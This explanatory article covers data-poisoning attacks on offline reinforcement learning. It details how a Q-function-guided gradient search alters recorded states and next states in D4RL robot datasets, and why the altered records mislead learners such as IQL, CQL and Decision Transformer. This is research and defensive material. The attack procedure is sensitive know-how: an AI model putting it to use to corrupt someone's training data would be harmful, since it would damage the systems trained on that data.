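# Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning Data by Altering States with a Pretrained Q-Function

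## What is offline reinforcement learning, and how can its data be poisoned?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed collection of recorded experience. In online reinforcement learning, the older and more familiar form, a program repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts. An offline algorithm must instead learn the best decision rule it can from a log produced by a human operator, an older controller or a half-trained program, without trying any actions itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Letting a partially trained program treat patients would be unacceptable, but past patients' treatment records already exist.

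Anyone who can edit such a log can change what the algorithm learns from it, without access to the algorithm or to the machine it will control. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark from several such edits. In one, the attacker trains a scoring function on the clean data, then shifts some of the recorded situations, each within a fixed distance, to where the function gives the recorded decision its lowest score.

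### States, actions and values

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, that must hop forwards. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, its state, s, consists of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The action, a, consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the three joints. After each action the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a reward, r: one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, which usually means a fall, or after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

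Each step of this process yields one record, (s, a, r, s'), where s' is the next state. An offline dataset is a large collection of these records.

A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Two functions keep track of such sums. V(s) is the discounted reward to expect from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on; researchers call an estimate of it a Q-function or a critic. The two fit together:

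Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s')]

where E stands for the average over the next states that might follow. For a Hopper that earns three points a step and never falls, V is about 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. A torque that topples the robot at once has a Q-value of only a few points, because every later reward disappears with the end of the episode.

### Why a fixed log leads to overvaluation

The algorithm isn't given the true values, so it estimates them from the records. For each record, it computes a target, r + γV(s'), which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value it currently estimates for the next state. The difference between this target and the current estimate Q(s,a) is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and training adjusts the critic to shrink this error. Because the target itself contains an estimate, an error in the value of s' passes into the value of s, and from there into the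 values of the states that lead to s.

In plain Q-learning, V(s') is the highest Q-value of any action in s'. For a given posture of the Hopper, a fixed dataset may hold only one set of torques, but the critic is a neural network and returns a value for every other set as well. Some of those values are too high and some too low, and taking the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, attribute the frequent overestimation in offline training to taking this maximum. An online learner would soon try the overrated torques, see the Hopper fall and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try them, so the error remains and keeps spreading through the targets.

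Restricting the algorithm to recorded behaviour would remove the danger but also most of the benefit. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, because a policy must act differently from the logged behaviour to outperform it. The critic must then evaluate states and actions distributed differently from those it was trained on, a mismatch known as distributional shift.

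### Four families of learner

Offline algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this problem, and they use the recorded states in different ways too.

Behaviour cloning (BC) ignores rewards and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It estimates no values, so it avoids overestimating them, but it cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Its mistakes can also compound over long episodes, because one mistake can carry the robot into unfamiliar states where it makes more. Levine and colleagues cite a bound under which the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length.

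Pessimistic critics keep the maximisation but lower the values of actions that the data do not support. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this by adding a penalty to the critic's loss. EDAC and MSG each train an ensemble of Q-functions and use a value estimate that is lower where the Q-functions disagree, as they tend to do on unfamiliar actions.

Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions, as behaviour cloning does, but gives more weight to those that turned out well. The best-known example is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues designed so that it never asks the critic about an unrecorded action. It has three losses, each an average over the dataset. The first two are for minimising and the third is for maximising:

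- State value: E[ |τ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| · (Q(s,a) − V(s))² ]
- Critic: E[ (r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² ]
- Policy: E[ exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s) ]

The first loss replaces the maximum with an expectile, an average that weights values above it differently from values below it. The term 1(Q(s,a) < V(s)) equals one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise, so with τ = 0.7 an action valued above V(s) gets a weight of 0.7 and one valued below it gets 0.3. Suppose the log contains two actions for a state, equally often, worth 0 and 10. An ordinary average would put V(s) at 5, but this loss puts it at 7, or at 9 if τ is 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action, and the calculation never uses unrecorded actions.

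The second loss is the squared TD error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep it separate from the first because applying the lopsided average directly to the targets would make an action look good if it once led to a good state by luck. The ordinary squared error averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

The third loss is weighted behaviour cloning. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s), called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the state's benchmark, and β sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With β = 3, the value Yang and colleagues use, an action with an advantage of 0.5 weighs about twenty times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on the data "without explicitly maximizing over unsupported actions". Sparse Q-learning (SQL) is in the same family but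 fits the values differently.

Sequence models do not use a critic. The standard example is Decision Transformer, a network of the kind used for language. As Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, the network takes as input a stretch of an episode, written as a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go" (the reward still to come before the episode ends), and learns to predict the next action. To use it, one enters a high return-to-go, and the network produces the actions that usually go with such a return.

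### Attacks on the data and attacks on the finished agent

An attacker can use false states against a robot like the Hopper in two ways, and the literature uses the word "robust" for defences against either. In a test-time attack, the policy has learned from accurate data, and the attacker falsifies the readings it receives while it runs. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the attacker edits the log before training and does not interfere afterwards. The robot then runs with accurate sensors, so any failure comes from what it learned. Yang and colleagues study poisoning, so they test every trained agent in a clean simulator. They note that most earlier work on robust offline learning dealt with the test-time problem.

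A method that withstands disturbed readings at test time may not withstand poisoned training data. RORL, which was built for disturbed readings, failed when Xu and colleagues poisoned the training data and also disturbed the readings at test time. The experiment altered states, actions and rewards together and at random, so the effect of any single kind of edit is hard to judge from it.

A record has four parts, and Yang and colleagues alter each of them in turn:

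- The state, s. The log then shows the Hopper applying its torques in a posture in which it never applied them. Papers call this an observation attack.
- The action, a. The posture is right, but the torques are not the ones that produced the outcome.
- The reward, r. A stumble can look profitable, or a clean hop costly.
- The next state, s'. The log misreports where the action led, which amounts to false physics, hence the usual name "dynamics attack".

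Whether an attacker can alter s and s' separately depends on how the file stores them. In an unbroken episode, the state that ends one record also begins the next. Yang and colleagues use tuple storage, which keeps both copies, so an attacker can alter one and leave the other intact. Trajectory storage keeps each episode as a single sequence and each state only once, so changing a state affects two neighbouring steps. Xu and colleagues chose this layout because Decision Transformer reads whole sequences, and it leaves three parts to attack instead of four. The attacks tested on the two layouts therefore differ slightly, even where they use the same formula to change the state.

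### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Evaluating a policy learned from logged data requires running it, which is difficult with patients or real vehicles. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses simulators, and provides a collection of offline datasets with a matching simulator for each task. Most tests of poisoning use three of its simulated robots: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running figure.

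Each robot comes with several datasets of different quality. For the "medium" dataset, Fu and colleagues trained an agent online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, stopped before it was fully competent and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. The "medium-replay" dataset instead contains everything the agent experienced on the way to that level, including its early failures. Yang and colleagues chose medium-replay for their main tests because they considered such a mixture closer to real data. It is also smaller than the medium dataset. In its second version, Xu and colleagues count 402,000 records for Hopper, 302,000 for Walker2d and 202,000 for HalfCheetah. The Hopper count is about twice that of the original release. The Hopper records come from 2,041 episodes, and since 402,000 steps could fill only 402 full-length episodes, at least four in five must have ended early,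 many of them because the robot fell.

Rewards on the three robots differ in size, so D4RL converts the return, the total reward of an episode, into a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

An agent that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0, and a soft actor-critic agent trained online scores 100. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. On HalfCheetah, where the expert's return is 12,135, behaviour cloning on the medium-replay data achieved a return of 4,492, which is a score of 38.4.

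The same experiments by Fu and colleagues illustrate how much overvaluation can hurt performance even on clean data. Soft actor-critic, which defines the expert when trained online, scored −2.4 on HalfCheetah when trained only on the medium-replay log, which is worse than acting at random. CQL, which penalises unsupported actions, scored 46.2 on the same log.

D4RL remains the default benchmark, but Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minari* that its datasets depend on unmaintained versions of the simulator. They have built a new collection on current software, with BC, CQL and IQL still among the baselines. Their expert agents for HalfCheetah and Walker2d are stronger than D4RL's by factors of 1.34 and 1.49, so a score of 100 in the new collection represents a higher return. Yang and colleagues report their poisoning results on the older D4RL scale, so their scores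 must be converted before they can be compared with scores from the new collection.

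## What does the attacker need, and how are the states altered?

An attacker who uses a Q-function to poison a dataset must be able to read the data before changing it. Yang and colleagues train the attacker's critic, Q_p, on the clean dataset, then select a share c of the records at random and overwrite the state in each. At their usual rate of c = 0.3, the attacker alters 120,600 of the 402,000 Hopper records. Someone else then chooses the learner, its settings and the length of training.

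The attacker doesn't need to know which learner will use the file. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier form of the attack to next states. They computed the poisoned records once, saved them and loaded them for later training.

The attack needs a modest amount of computation. On Hopper, Yang and colleagues measured 14.1 seconds for every 1,000 updates of EDAC, the ensemble method that supplies their attacker's critic. At that speed, the three million updates they give each learner would take about twelve hours. Altering the states takes far fewer gradient calculations. At 100 for each of 120,600 states, the total is about 12 million, compared with 768 million for three million updates on batches of 256 records.

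The attacker draws the records at random, but could do more damage by choosing those whose alteration is most harmful, for instance based on their TD errors.

### How realistic is this access?

Yang and colleagues write that records can be corrupted during storage, writing, reading, transmission or processing, and that hackers can change data already loaded into memory. An intruder or a dishonest employee with full access to a company's database would fit the threat model. So would someone who downloads a public dataset such as D4RL, alters it and republishes it, since anyone can train a critic on the clean version.

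Other examples in this literature fit less well. Yang and colleagues open with annotators who help train a language model and deliberately give high rewards to harmful answers. Such an annotator controls the labels on a small part of the data and usually can't see the rest. Ye and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles misled by contaminated traffic signs. Someone who tampers with a sign affects what the car records from then on, but has no finished log to train a critic on.

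An attacker of that kind would need a critic trained on older data. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests a similar case, in which the learner continues training online after its offline phase, and an attacker who already has a critic alters the next state in each new record with probability 0.5.

If the data is stored as tuples and the records are kept in order, the owner could also find and restore almost every altered state by comparing neighbouring records. The original state still appears as the next state in the record before it. The exception is the first state of each episode, which has no second copy.

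Trajectory storage doesn't allow such a comparison, but the edits are still noticeable. The Hopper simulator advances by 0.008 seconds per record, so even at a vertical speed of two metres per second the torso moves only 1.6 centimetres between records. A shift of one standard deviation will usually look like a jump. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) plots Hopper episodes before and after adding random noise to some states, and the altered episodes show visible breaks.

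Yang and colleagues alter each part of a record independently to show which part is most vulnerable and to match a standard theoretical model, in which an attacker may change a fraction of the records in any way. Their benchmark is therefore better evidence of how learners respond to altered states than of whether a real attacker could avoid detection.

### The optimisation problem

For each chosen record, the attacker keeps the recorded action a and looks for the nearby state in which Q_p gives that action its lowest value:

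ŝ = argmin over x of Q_p(x, a), subject to |x_i − s_i| ≤ ε · std_i for every dimension i

"Argmin" means the state at which the lowest value occurs. Yang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues print "min" instead, but that would mean the lowest value itself, which is a number and can't replace a state.

Here std_i is the standard deviation of dimension i over all states in the dataset, and ε is usually 1. Scaling by std_i lets a single ε set the limits for heights in metres, angles in radians and several kinds of velocity. A change of one standard deviation is large. If the torso heights in a log roughly follow a normal distribution, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and an attacker can change an average height to any value in that range.

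Each dimension of the state has its own limit, independent of the others, so the limits form a box around the recorded state. A Hopper state has eleven dimensions, and the attacker may push all of them to their limits at once. The box therefore includes combinations of height, angle and velocity that the robot could never reach. The clean log contains no examples of these combinations, so Q_p's values for them are extrapolations.

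The altered record pairs a possibly sensible action with a state in which Q_p assigns that action a low value. The reward and next state are still those that followed the true state, and this mismatch could mislead a learner.

Yang and colleagues attack actions with the same method, keeping the state and searching for the nearby action with the lowest value.

### Finding the altered state

Because Q_p is a neural network, no simple formula gives its lowest point in the box. Yang and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a method best known from attacks on image classifiers. They write the altered state as ŝ = s + z · std(s), where z has one entry per dimension, so the limits become −ε ≤ z_i ≤ ε for every entry. The procedure for one record is as follows:

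1. Choose a starting z with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Calculate Q_p(s + z · std(s), a) and its gradient with respect to z. The weights of Q_p stay fixed.
3. Subtract 0.01 times the gradient from z.
4. Clip z, which means setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until z has had 100 updates, then replace s by s + z · std(s).

Yang and colleagues give the range of the starting z but don't say how they choose a point within it. They also call the procedure gradient descent without naming an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Both details can change the result.

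### A worked example

Suppose a state has two dimensions and, for the recorded action, Q_p = 3s₁ − s₂. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, ε is 1, and the recorded state is (1, 4), where Q_p is −1. The attacker may move s₁ between 0.5 and 1.5, and s₂ between 2 and 6. Since Q_p rises with s₁ and falls with s₂, its minimum in this range is −4.5, at (0.5, 6), which is 3.5 lower than at the recorded state.

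Random state noise, the comparison condition, picks a point uniformly from the same rectangle. In terms of z, the critic is

Q_p = −1 + 1.5z₁ − 2z₂

A uniform variable between −1 and 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. The noise therefore changes Q_p by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √((1.5² + 2²)/3), or about 1.44. The deliberate change is 2.4 times this standard deviation.

The gap widens in states with more dimensions, because random changes in different dimensions partly cancel while the attacker's add up. With a linear critic and d equally influential dimensions, the ratio is √(3d), or about 5.7 for the eleven dimensions of a Hopper state.

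The gradient with respect to z is (1.5, −2) everywhere, so each plain gradient step subtracts 0.015 from z₁ and adds 0.02 to z₂. If the search starts from the recorded state (z = 0), z₂ reaches its limit after 50 steps and z₁ after 67. Clipping then undoes the remaining steps.

The worst starting point is the opposite corner, z = (1, −1), from which both entries must cross the full width of the box. The second reaches its limit exactly at step 100, but the first would need 134 steps and reaches only −0.5. The search ends at the state (0.75, 6), with a fall of 2.75 instead of 3.5. If the attacker draws the starting point uniformly from the box, a quarter of the searches leave z₁ short of its limit, but the average fall is still 3.41.

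The figures would be different with Adam, the optimiser Yang and colleagues use to train their networks, because it rescales the steps. Under a constant gradient, Adam would move every entry by about 0.01 per step, regardless of the critic's slope. Each entry could then move by 1 in total, enough to reach the limit from the centre but not from the opposite side. A search from the worst corner would end at z = 0, the unaltered state, and the average fall from a random start would be about 2.63.

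### Flat and steep critics

With plain gradient steps, the scale of the critic also matters. If the rewards in the example were 100 times smaller, Q_p would be 0.03s₁ − 0.01s₂. The lowest point of the box would still be (0.5, 6), but the gradient would be (0.015, −0.02), and the two entries would move by only 0.015 and 0.02 over the whole search. From a random start, the result would be practically the same as random state noise. An experimenter might then conclude that a learner withstands the Q-minimising state attack when the search had hardly moved.

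The search takes 100 steps with a step size of 0.01, for a total of 1, so under a constant gradient each entry of z moves by as much as Q_p changes over one standard deviation of that dimension. With ε = 1, an entry that starts at the centre can reach the limit only if that change is at least 1, and an entry that starts at the opposite limit can reach it only if the change is at least 2.

For the simulated robots, this is probably enough in most dimensions that matter. For a Hopper with a value of about 300, a change of 1 is about 0.3%. It would be a serious obstacle in a task whose only reward is one point for reaching a goal, because true Q-values there lie between 0 and 1. AntMaze, a set of maze tasks in D4RL, has this kind of reward, but Yang and colleagues tested only random corruption on it.

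Very steep critics cause the opposite problem. Suppose that along one dimension Q_p equals 100z², which is lowest at z = 0. The gradient is 200z, so a step size of 0.01 subtracts 2z and turns z into −z. A search that starts at 0.5 alternates between −0.5 and 0.5, and is back at 0.5 after 100 steps. Such large steps do no harm on a straight slope, where clipping stops them at the correct limit, but they can miss a low point inside the box if the surface is curved.

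Even with suitable steps, the search may stop at a local minimum of Q_p when the box contains a lower one. Running it from several starting points and keeping the lowest result would reduce this risk. Comparing the average fall in Q_p at the altered states with the fall under random noise would show directly how well the search had worked. A trained agent's score can't show this, because it also depends on how robust the learner is.

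### Altering the next state

The next-state attack uses the same limits and the same kind of search, but a record doesn't contain the action that followed s'. Yang and colleagues therefore take that action from the attacker's own policy, π_p, which they train together with Q_p:

ŝ' = argmin over x of Q_p(x, π_p(x)), subject to |x_i − s'_i| ≤ ε · std_i for every dimension i

Q_p(x, π_p(x)) estimates the value of being in state x and following the attacker's policy from there. The attack replaces the true next state with a nearby one for which this estimate is as low as possible. This can affect training because most critics learn from the target r + γV(s'), which depends on the next state s'.

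Ye and colleagues print a different formula, which minimises Q_p(s', π_p(x)). The critic receives the true next state s', and only the policy receives the altered state x. This finds a false state, not necessarily one of low value, that would lead the policy to choose a bad action for the true state.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let Q_p(s, a) = 2s − (a − s)², so that the best action in any state is a = s, and suppose the policy chooses it. The true next state is 1, with a value of 2, and the attacker may change it to any x between 0 and 2. Yang and colleagues' formula reduces to minimising 2x, which gives x = 0, with a value of 0.

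The formula that Ye and colleagues print reduces to minimising 2 − (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 0 and x = 2 equally. But a learner with accurate values would assign 4 to the state x = 2, so an attack that chose that state would make the recorded action look better than it was. The gradient is zero at the true state, x = 1, so a search that starts there never moves.

### The origin in attacks on running agents

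Ye and colleagues' version makes more sense in an attack on a running agent, where the idea of searching with a critic originated. Yang, Xu and Liu and their respective colleagues all cite a 2020 study of false observations by Huan Zhang and colleagues as a precedent for their gradient search. In that setting, the robot is in state s but its sensors report ŝ, so it takes the action π(ŝ), which the simulator applies to the true state. An attacker with a critic therefore looks for the reading that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)). The tests of RORL, the method built for disturbed readings, include one called "min Q" that uses the same criterion.

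The Q-minimising state attack takes an action already recorded in the log and searches for a false state in which that action has a low value under Q_p. The search needs only Q_p and the recorded action because no policy has to react to the false state, whereas an attack on a running agent must lead the policy to choose a bad action in the real state.

Zhang and colleagues also warned that this kind of attack depends on how accurate its critic is. If the critic misjudges actions, the search goes in the wrong direction, and an agent may appear robust only because the attack was weak. Xu and colleagues do without a critic in their own test-time experiments. They sample 50 false readings around the true state and use the one that most changes a trained policy's action.

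The warning applies at least as strongly to poisoning. A critic used against a running agent receives the true state, which may well resemble its training data, whereas in the Q-minimising state attack, Q_p must evaluate the recorded action in an altered state that may resemble nothing in the log.

### Which critic the attacker uses

For the critic, Ye and colleagues used MSG on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but EDAC on Hopper, because EDAC performed much better than MSG on clean Hopper data. This is a sensible precaution, although a critic that leads to a good policy may still give inaccurate values for good actions in unfamiliar states.

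Yang and colleagues use EDAC throughout and minimise the average of its Q-functions. Minimising a single network's Q-function would tend to find states that the network undervalues by mistake, which mirrors the overvaluation problem in offline learning. Averaging reduces these errors. If ten networks made independent errors of equal size, averaging would cut the typical error to about 32% of its original size. Networks trained on the same log share some of their errors, so the real gain is smaller.

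EDAC's pessimism may also affect which altered states the search finds. The attacker minimises the networks' average value rather than EDAC's more pessimistic estimate, so disagreement among the networks doesn't directly lower the objective. But the networks were trained on pessimistic targets, so their average is still somewhat pessimistic. A low value may therefore mean that the action is bad in the altered state, or only that the state-action pair is unlike the training data.

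Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues train an IQL critic instead. IQL is faster, taking 8.7 seconds per 1,000 updates in the Hopper timings by Yang and colleagues. However, IQL evaluates its critic only on recorded state-action pairs, while the attack pairs recorded actions with new states. IQL's training does not determine the critic's values for these new pairs, so a low value may reflect real danger or an extrapolation error.

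The attacker's critic sometimes comes from the same algorithm as the learner. Yang and colleagues use EDAC both for the attack and as a learner, and Liu and colleagues do the same with IQL. If one EDAC critic gives a state a low value, another trained on similar data may do so too, which could make the attack more effective against EDAC than against other learners. Measuring this would require attacking the same learners with several different critics.

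### Settings across the papers

The papers share the basic method but differ in the critic, the part of the record they alter and the length of the search. The table lists the settings of their main critic-guided attacks on states or next states.

| Source | Attacker's critic | Altered part | Gradient steps | c | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | MSG, or EDAC on Hopper | Next state | 10 of size ε/10 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
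| Yang and colleagues | Average of EDAC | State or next state, separately | 100 of size 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | IQL | State, in trajectory storage | 100 of size 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | IQL | State, or state and action together, in trajectory storage | 100 of size 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 |
| *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* | Average of EDAC | Next state, online phase only | 2 of size 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

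Ye and colleagues set the rate and scale separately for each robot because some tasks tolerate corruption better than others. They altered 30% of the HalfCheetah records by up to 1.2 standard deviations, but only 10% of the Walker2d records by up to 0.3. These different settings make it hard to tell from their results which robot is more vulnerable.

The search in *Robust Policy Expansion* is by far the shortest, at two steps. Starting from z = 0 in the worked example, it would move the entries by 0.3 and 0.4 and lower Q_p by 1.25, about 36% of the maximum possible decrease. With the same critic and the same ε, this attack can be considerably weaker than the 100-step version, though a steeper critic would make up for the difference.

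Yang and colleagues ran additional tests with ε = 2, which doubles the width of the box in every dimension. If the search still takes 100 steps of 0.01, it may stop short of the new limits. In the example, a search starting from z = 0 would move the two entries by 1.5 and 2, which lowers Q_p by 6.25, while the larger box allows a reduction of 7. In a dimension where Q_p changes by less than 1 per standard deviation, doubling ε would not change the result of a search that starts from the centre.

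Liu and colleagues add a joint attack, which searches over the state and action together and also reverses the sign of the reward. With a perfect search, the joint attack reaches a value of Q_p at least as low as the state attack, since it could always leave the action unchanged. But it doesn't isolate the effect of altering states, because it also alters the action and the reward.

The same corruption rate affects more records with trajectory storage than with tuple storage. With tuple storage, altering 30% of the states affects 30% of the records. With trajectory storage, each altered state affects two records. If an attacker alters 30% of the states at random, a record is unaffected only if neither of its states is altered, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. About 51% of the records that a critic-based learner receives then contain at least one false state. The search lowers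 Q_p only for the action taken from the altered state, so the attacker doesn't optimise the damage to the preceding record.

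## Why would a low-valued state mislead the learner?

The attacker searches for states that lower Q_p, but the purpose of the attack is to make someone else's policy earn less in the simulator. Yang and colleagues don't derive a connection between the two. The most plausible connection is through the TD error, and published work supports parts of it. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) relates a record's TD error to its influence on the learner's critic, and Yang and colleagues measured how false next states distort the targets. The steps in between are inferred from the learners' loss functions, not measured.

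### One altered record

Suppose a record has a reward of 1 and a next state with V(s') = 100. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Suppose the critic is accurate, so Q(s,a) is 100 and the TD error is zero. The attacker replaces s with a nearby state ŝ where Q_p(ŝ,a) = 60. The target stays at 100 because it depends only on the reward and the next state. If Q_p is right about ŝ, training now pushes the learner's critic to value the action at 100 in a state where it is worth 60, so the learner overvalues a poor action by up to 40.

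The same arithmetic applies to any record. Measured with the attacker's critic:

TD error after the edit = TD error before the edit + Q_p(s,a) − Q_p(ŝ,a)

When the search lowers Q_p, the signed TD error rises by the same amount, so the state that minimises Q_p also maximises this error. But if a record starts with a TD error of −40, lowering Q_p by 40 brings the error to zero and makes the record more consistent. Records with such large negative errors should be rare if the critic fits the clean data well.

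A record with a larger TD error tends to change the critic more during training. If δ is the TD error and the loss is ½δ², the gradient of the loss with respect to the critic's weights is −δ · ∇Q(s,a). For the same ∇Q, an error of 40 produces a gradient twenty times as large as an error of 2. Qiu and colleagues reach this formula through influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. The full estimate also requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which takes too much computation for a neural network. They leave out the inverse, assume that the size of ∇Q varies smoothly between records, and use |δ| alone to measure influence.

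The derivation is a reasonable first approximation, but it treats the target as fixed, although in training the target moves with the critic. An altered state may also lie far from the rest of the data, where the size of ∇Q may be unusual. And a record that changes the critic a lot doesn't necessarily make the policy worse.

Whether a low-valued state misleads the learner depends partly on why Q_p is low at ŝ. The value of an action is the value of the state plus the action's advantage, and the search minimises only the sum. For the Hopper, ŝ may be a posture so tilted that the robot will fall whatever it does. Copying the recorded torques there does no harm, although a critic that overvalues the posture may steer the robot towards it. Copying them does do harm if the robot could recover from ŝ, but only with different torques. If Q_p is wrong and the action is really worth 100 at ŝ, the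 altered record has an accurate target and does little damage to the critic.

### False next states and the storage format

If the attacker leaves s unchanged and changes s' to a state with value 60, the target falls to 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. The learner's critic then undervalues a sensible action in a genuine state.

| Edit | Pair that the critic learns | Target | Accurate value | Error in the target |
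|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s, a) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| s moves to ŝ | (ŝ, a) | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| s' moves to a state worth 60 | (s, a) | 60.4 | 100 | −39.6 |

The two errors are about equally large, but a learner that maximises value tends to choose overvalued actions. Undervaluing an action matters less if the same state has another good action.

When data is stored as trajectories, a single edit can cause both errors, because the altered state ŝ begins one record and ends the one before it. The target of the record that begins at ŝ is now 40 too high for that state, and the target of the preceding record falls by 39.6 if V(ŝ) is 60. However, the search lowers the value of the recorded action, not necessarily the value of the state. If a better action is available at ŝ, V(ŝ) may still be close to 100, and the preceding target hardly changes.

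The errors can also cancel during training. Suppose ŝ is so unlike the other states that the critic can fit it separately. The critic learns Q(ŝ,a) = 100 from the record that begins there, V(ŝ) rises to 100, and the preceding target returns to its correct value of 100. The episode is still an unbroken chain with one mislabelled state, and the values of all earlier states are right. In practice the errors cancel only partly, because a neural network can't fit each state separately. With tuple storage, a false next state begins no record, so the file contains nothing to correct its value. An edit therefore affects more records under trajectory storage, but it may damage the critic less per affected record.

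Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested consistent edits in a related setting. The victim is an agent that plans with a world model, a network that predicts the next state. The attacker poisons the data for the model's final round of training. The basic attack changes only next states, while the consistent attack also changes the copy of each next state that begins the following record. On a simulated walking humanoid, the average return was 868 without poisoning, 775 when the basic attack altered 10% of the records, and 784 when the consistent attack altered 5%. Hu and colleagues describe the consistent attack as weaker, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two attacks altered different shares of the records.

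### From the altered pair to the policy

The clean records around an altered record also affect the critic's prediction. Suppose ten records near ŝ contain actions similar to a. Seven are clean, with targets of 60, and three are altered, with targets of 100. If the critic is too smooth to fit the two groups separately, it minimises the squared error by predicting the average, 72, and so overvalues the action by 12.

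If there are no clean records nearby to counteract the altered one, the error approaches 40. This is likely when the search ends in a physically impossible state. But the robot will never be in such a state, so the error can harm the policy only by spreading to more realistic states through the network's shared weights.

The pessimism of CQL and the ensemble methods gives limited protection because the pair (ŝ,a) is in the data and so appears supported. A policy trained to maximise the critic will therefore tend to choose action a in states near ŝ. Ensembles retain some protection. Yang and colleagues found that the estimates of an ensemble's networks differed more for attacked records than for clean ones, and a larger difference lowers the value estimate.

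The error also travels backwards through the targets. If the policy chooses action a near ŝ and the critic overvalues it by 12, then V(ŝ) is 12 too high, and a record that leads there has a target that is 11.9 too high. Ten steps before ŝ, the error is still about 10.9, and it takes 69 steps to halve. These figures assume that each step leads reliably to the next. Where an action can lead to several states, accurate values for the others dilute the error. In the Hopper task, the critic could end up overvaluing actions that tip the robot over.

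IQL can either amplify an altered record or discard it. Suppose 70% of the records near ŝ are clean, with actions worth 60, and the other 30% are altered, with actions the critic has learned to value at 100. The ordinary average is 72, but IQL's lopsided average with τ = 0.7 puts V(ŝ) at 80. The actions in the altered records then have an advantage of +20, and those in the clean records have −20. With β = 3, their weights are exp(60) and exp(−60). Kostrikov and colleagues' released code caps weights at 100, but the clean records still have almost no weight, so the policy copies the actions in the altered ones.

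Suppose instead that clean records keep the critic's value for a near 60, while other actions at ŝ are worth 90. The advantage of a is strongly negative, so its weight is close to zero and the altered record has almost no effect on the policy. In a third case, ŝ is isolated, so a is the only action from which IQL can estimate V(ŝ). Q(ŝ,a) and V(ŝ) are equal, so the advantage is zero and the record gets a weight of 1, however false its target is.

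False next states affect IQL differently because they lower the values of good actions in genuine states. If other records keep V(s) high, those actions get a weight near zero, so the policy loses good examples without gaining bad ones.

Behaviour cloning uses no values, but it still learns to take action a in state ŝ. If 70% of the records near ŝ contain a torque of 0.5 and the altered 30% contain −0.5, a policy trained on squared error outputs 0.2. The low Q-value matters to behaviour cloning only if it reflects a bad action, since no action helps in a posture the robot can't recover from. Behaviour cloning doesn't use r or s', so with tuple storage, false rewards and next states can't affect it. Yang and colleagues report identical behaviour cloning scores under reward and next-state attacks on each robot.

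The theoretical analysis of IQL deals with this imitation error but not with overvaluation. It assumes that the learner has already found the correct value function, and it represents an altered state only as a change in how often each action appears in that state. Its bound on performance loss therefore doesn't cover altered states that corrupt the critic.

Decision Transformer has no critic either, but the return-to-go gives it similar false information. The altered sequence pairs a poor state ŝ with the high return that followed the true state, so the network learns that a successful robot takes action a in ŝ. When a user later asks for a high return and the robot reaches a state similar to ŝ, the network will tend to produce a.

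The network also reads the preceding steps, which can make a false state more or less misleading. Xu and colleagues use sequences of 20 steps, so an altered state is the current state in one prediction and part of the history in up to 19 later ones. With c = 0.3, a full-length sequence contains six false states on average, and only 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, of these sequences contain none. But the surrounding true states and actions remain in the sequence, so the network can learn to rely less on any single state.

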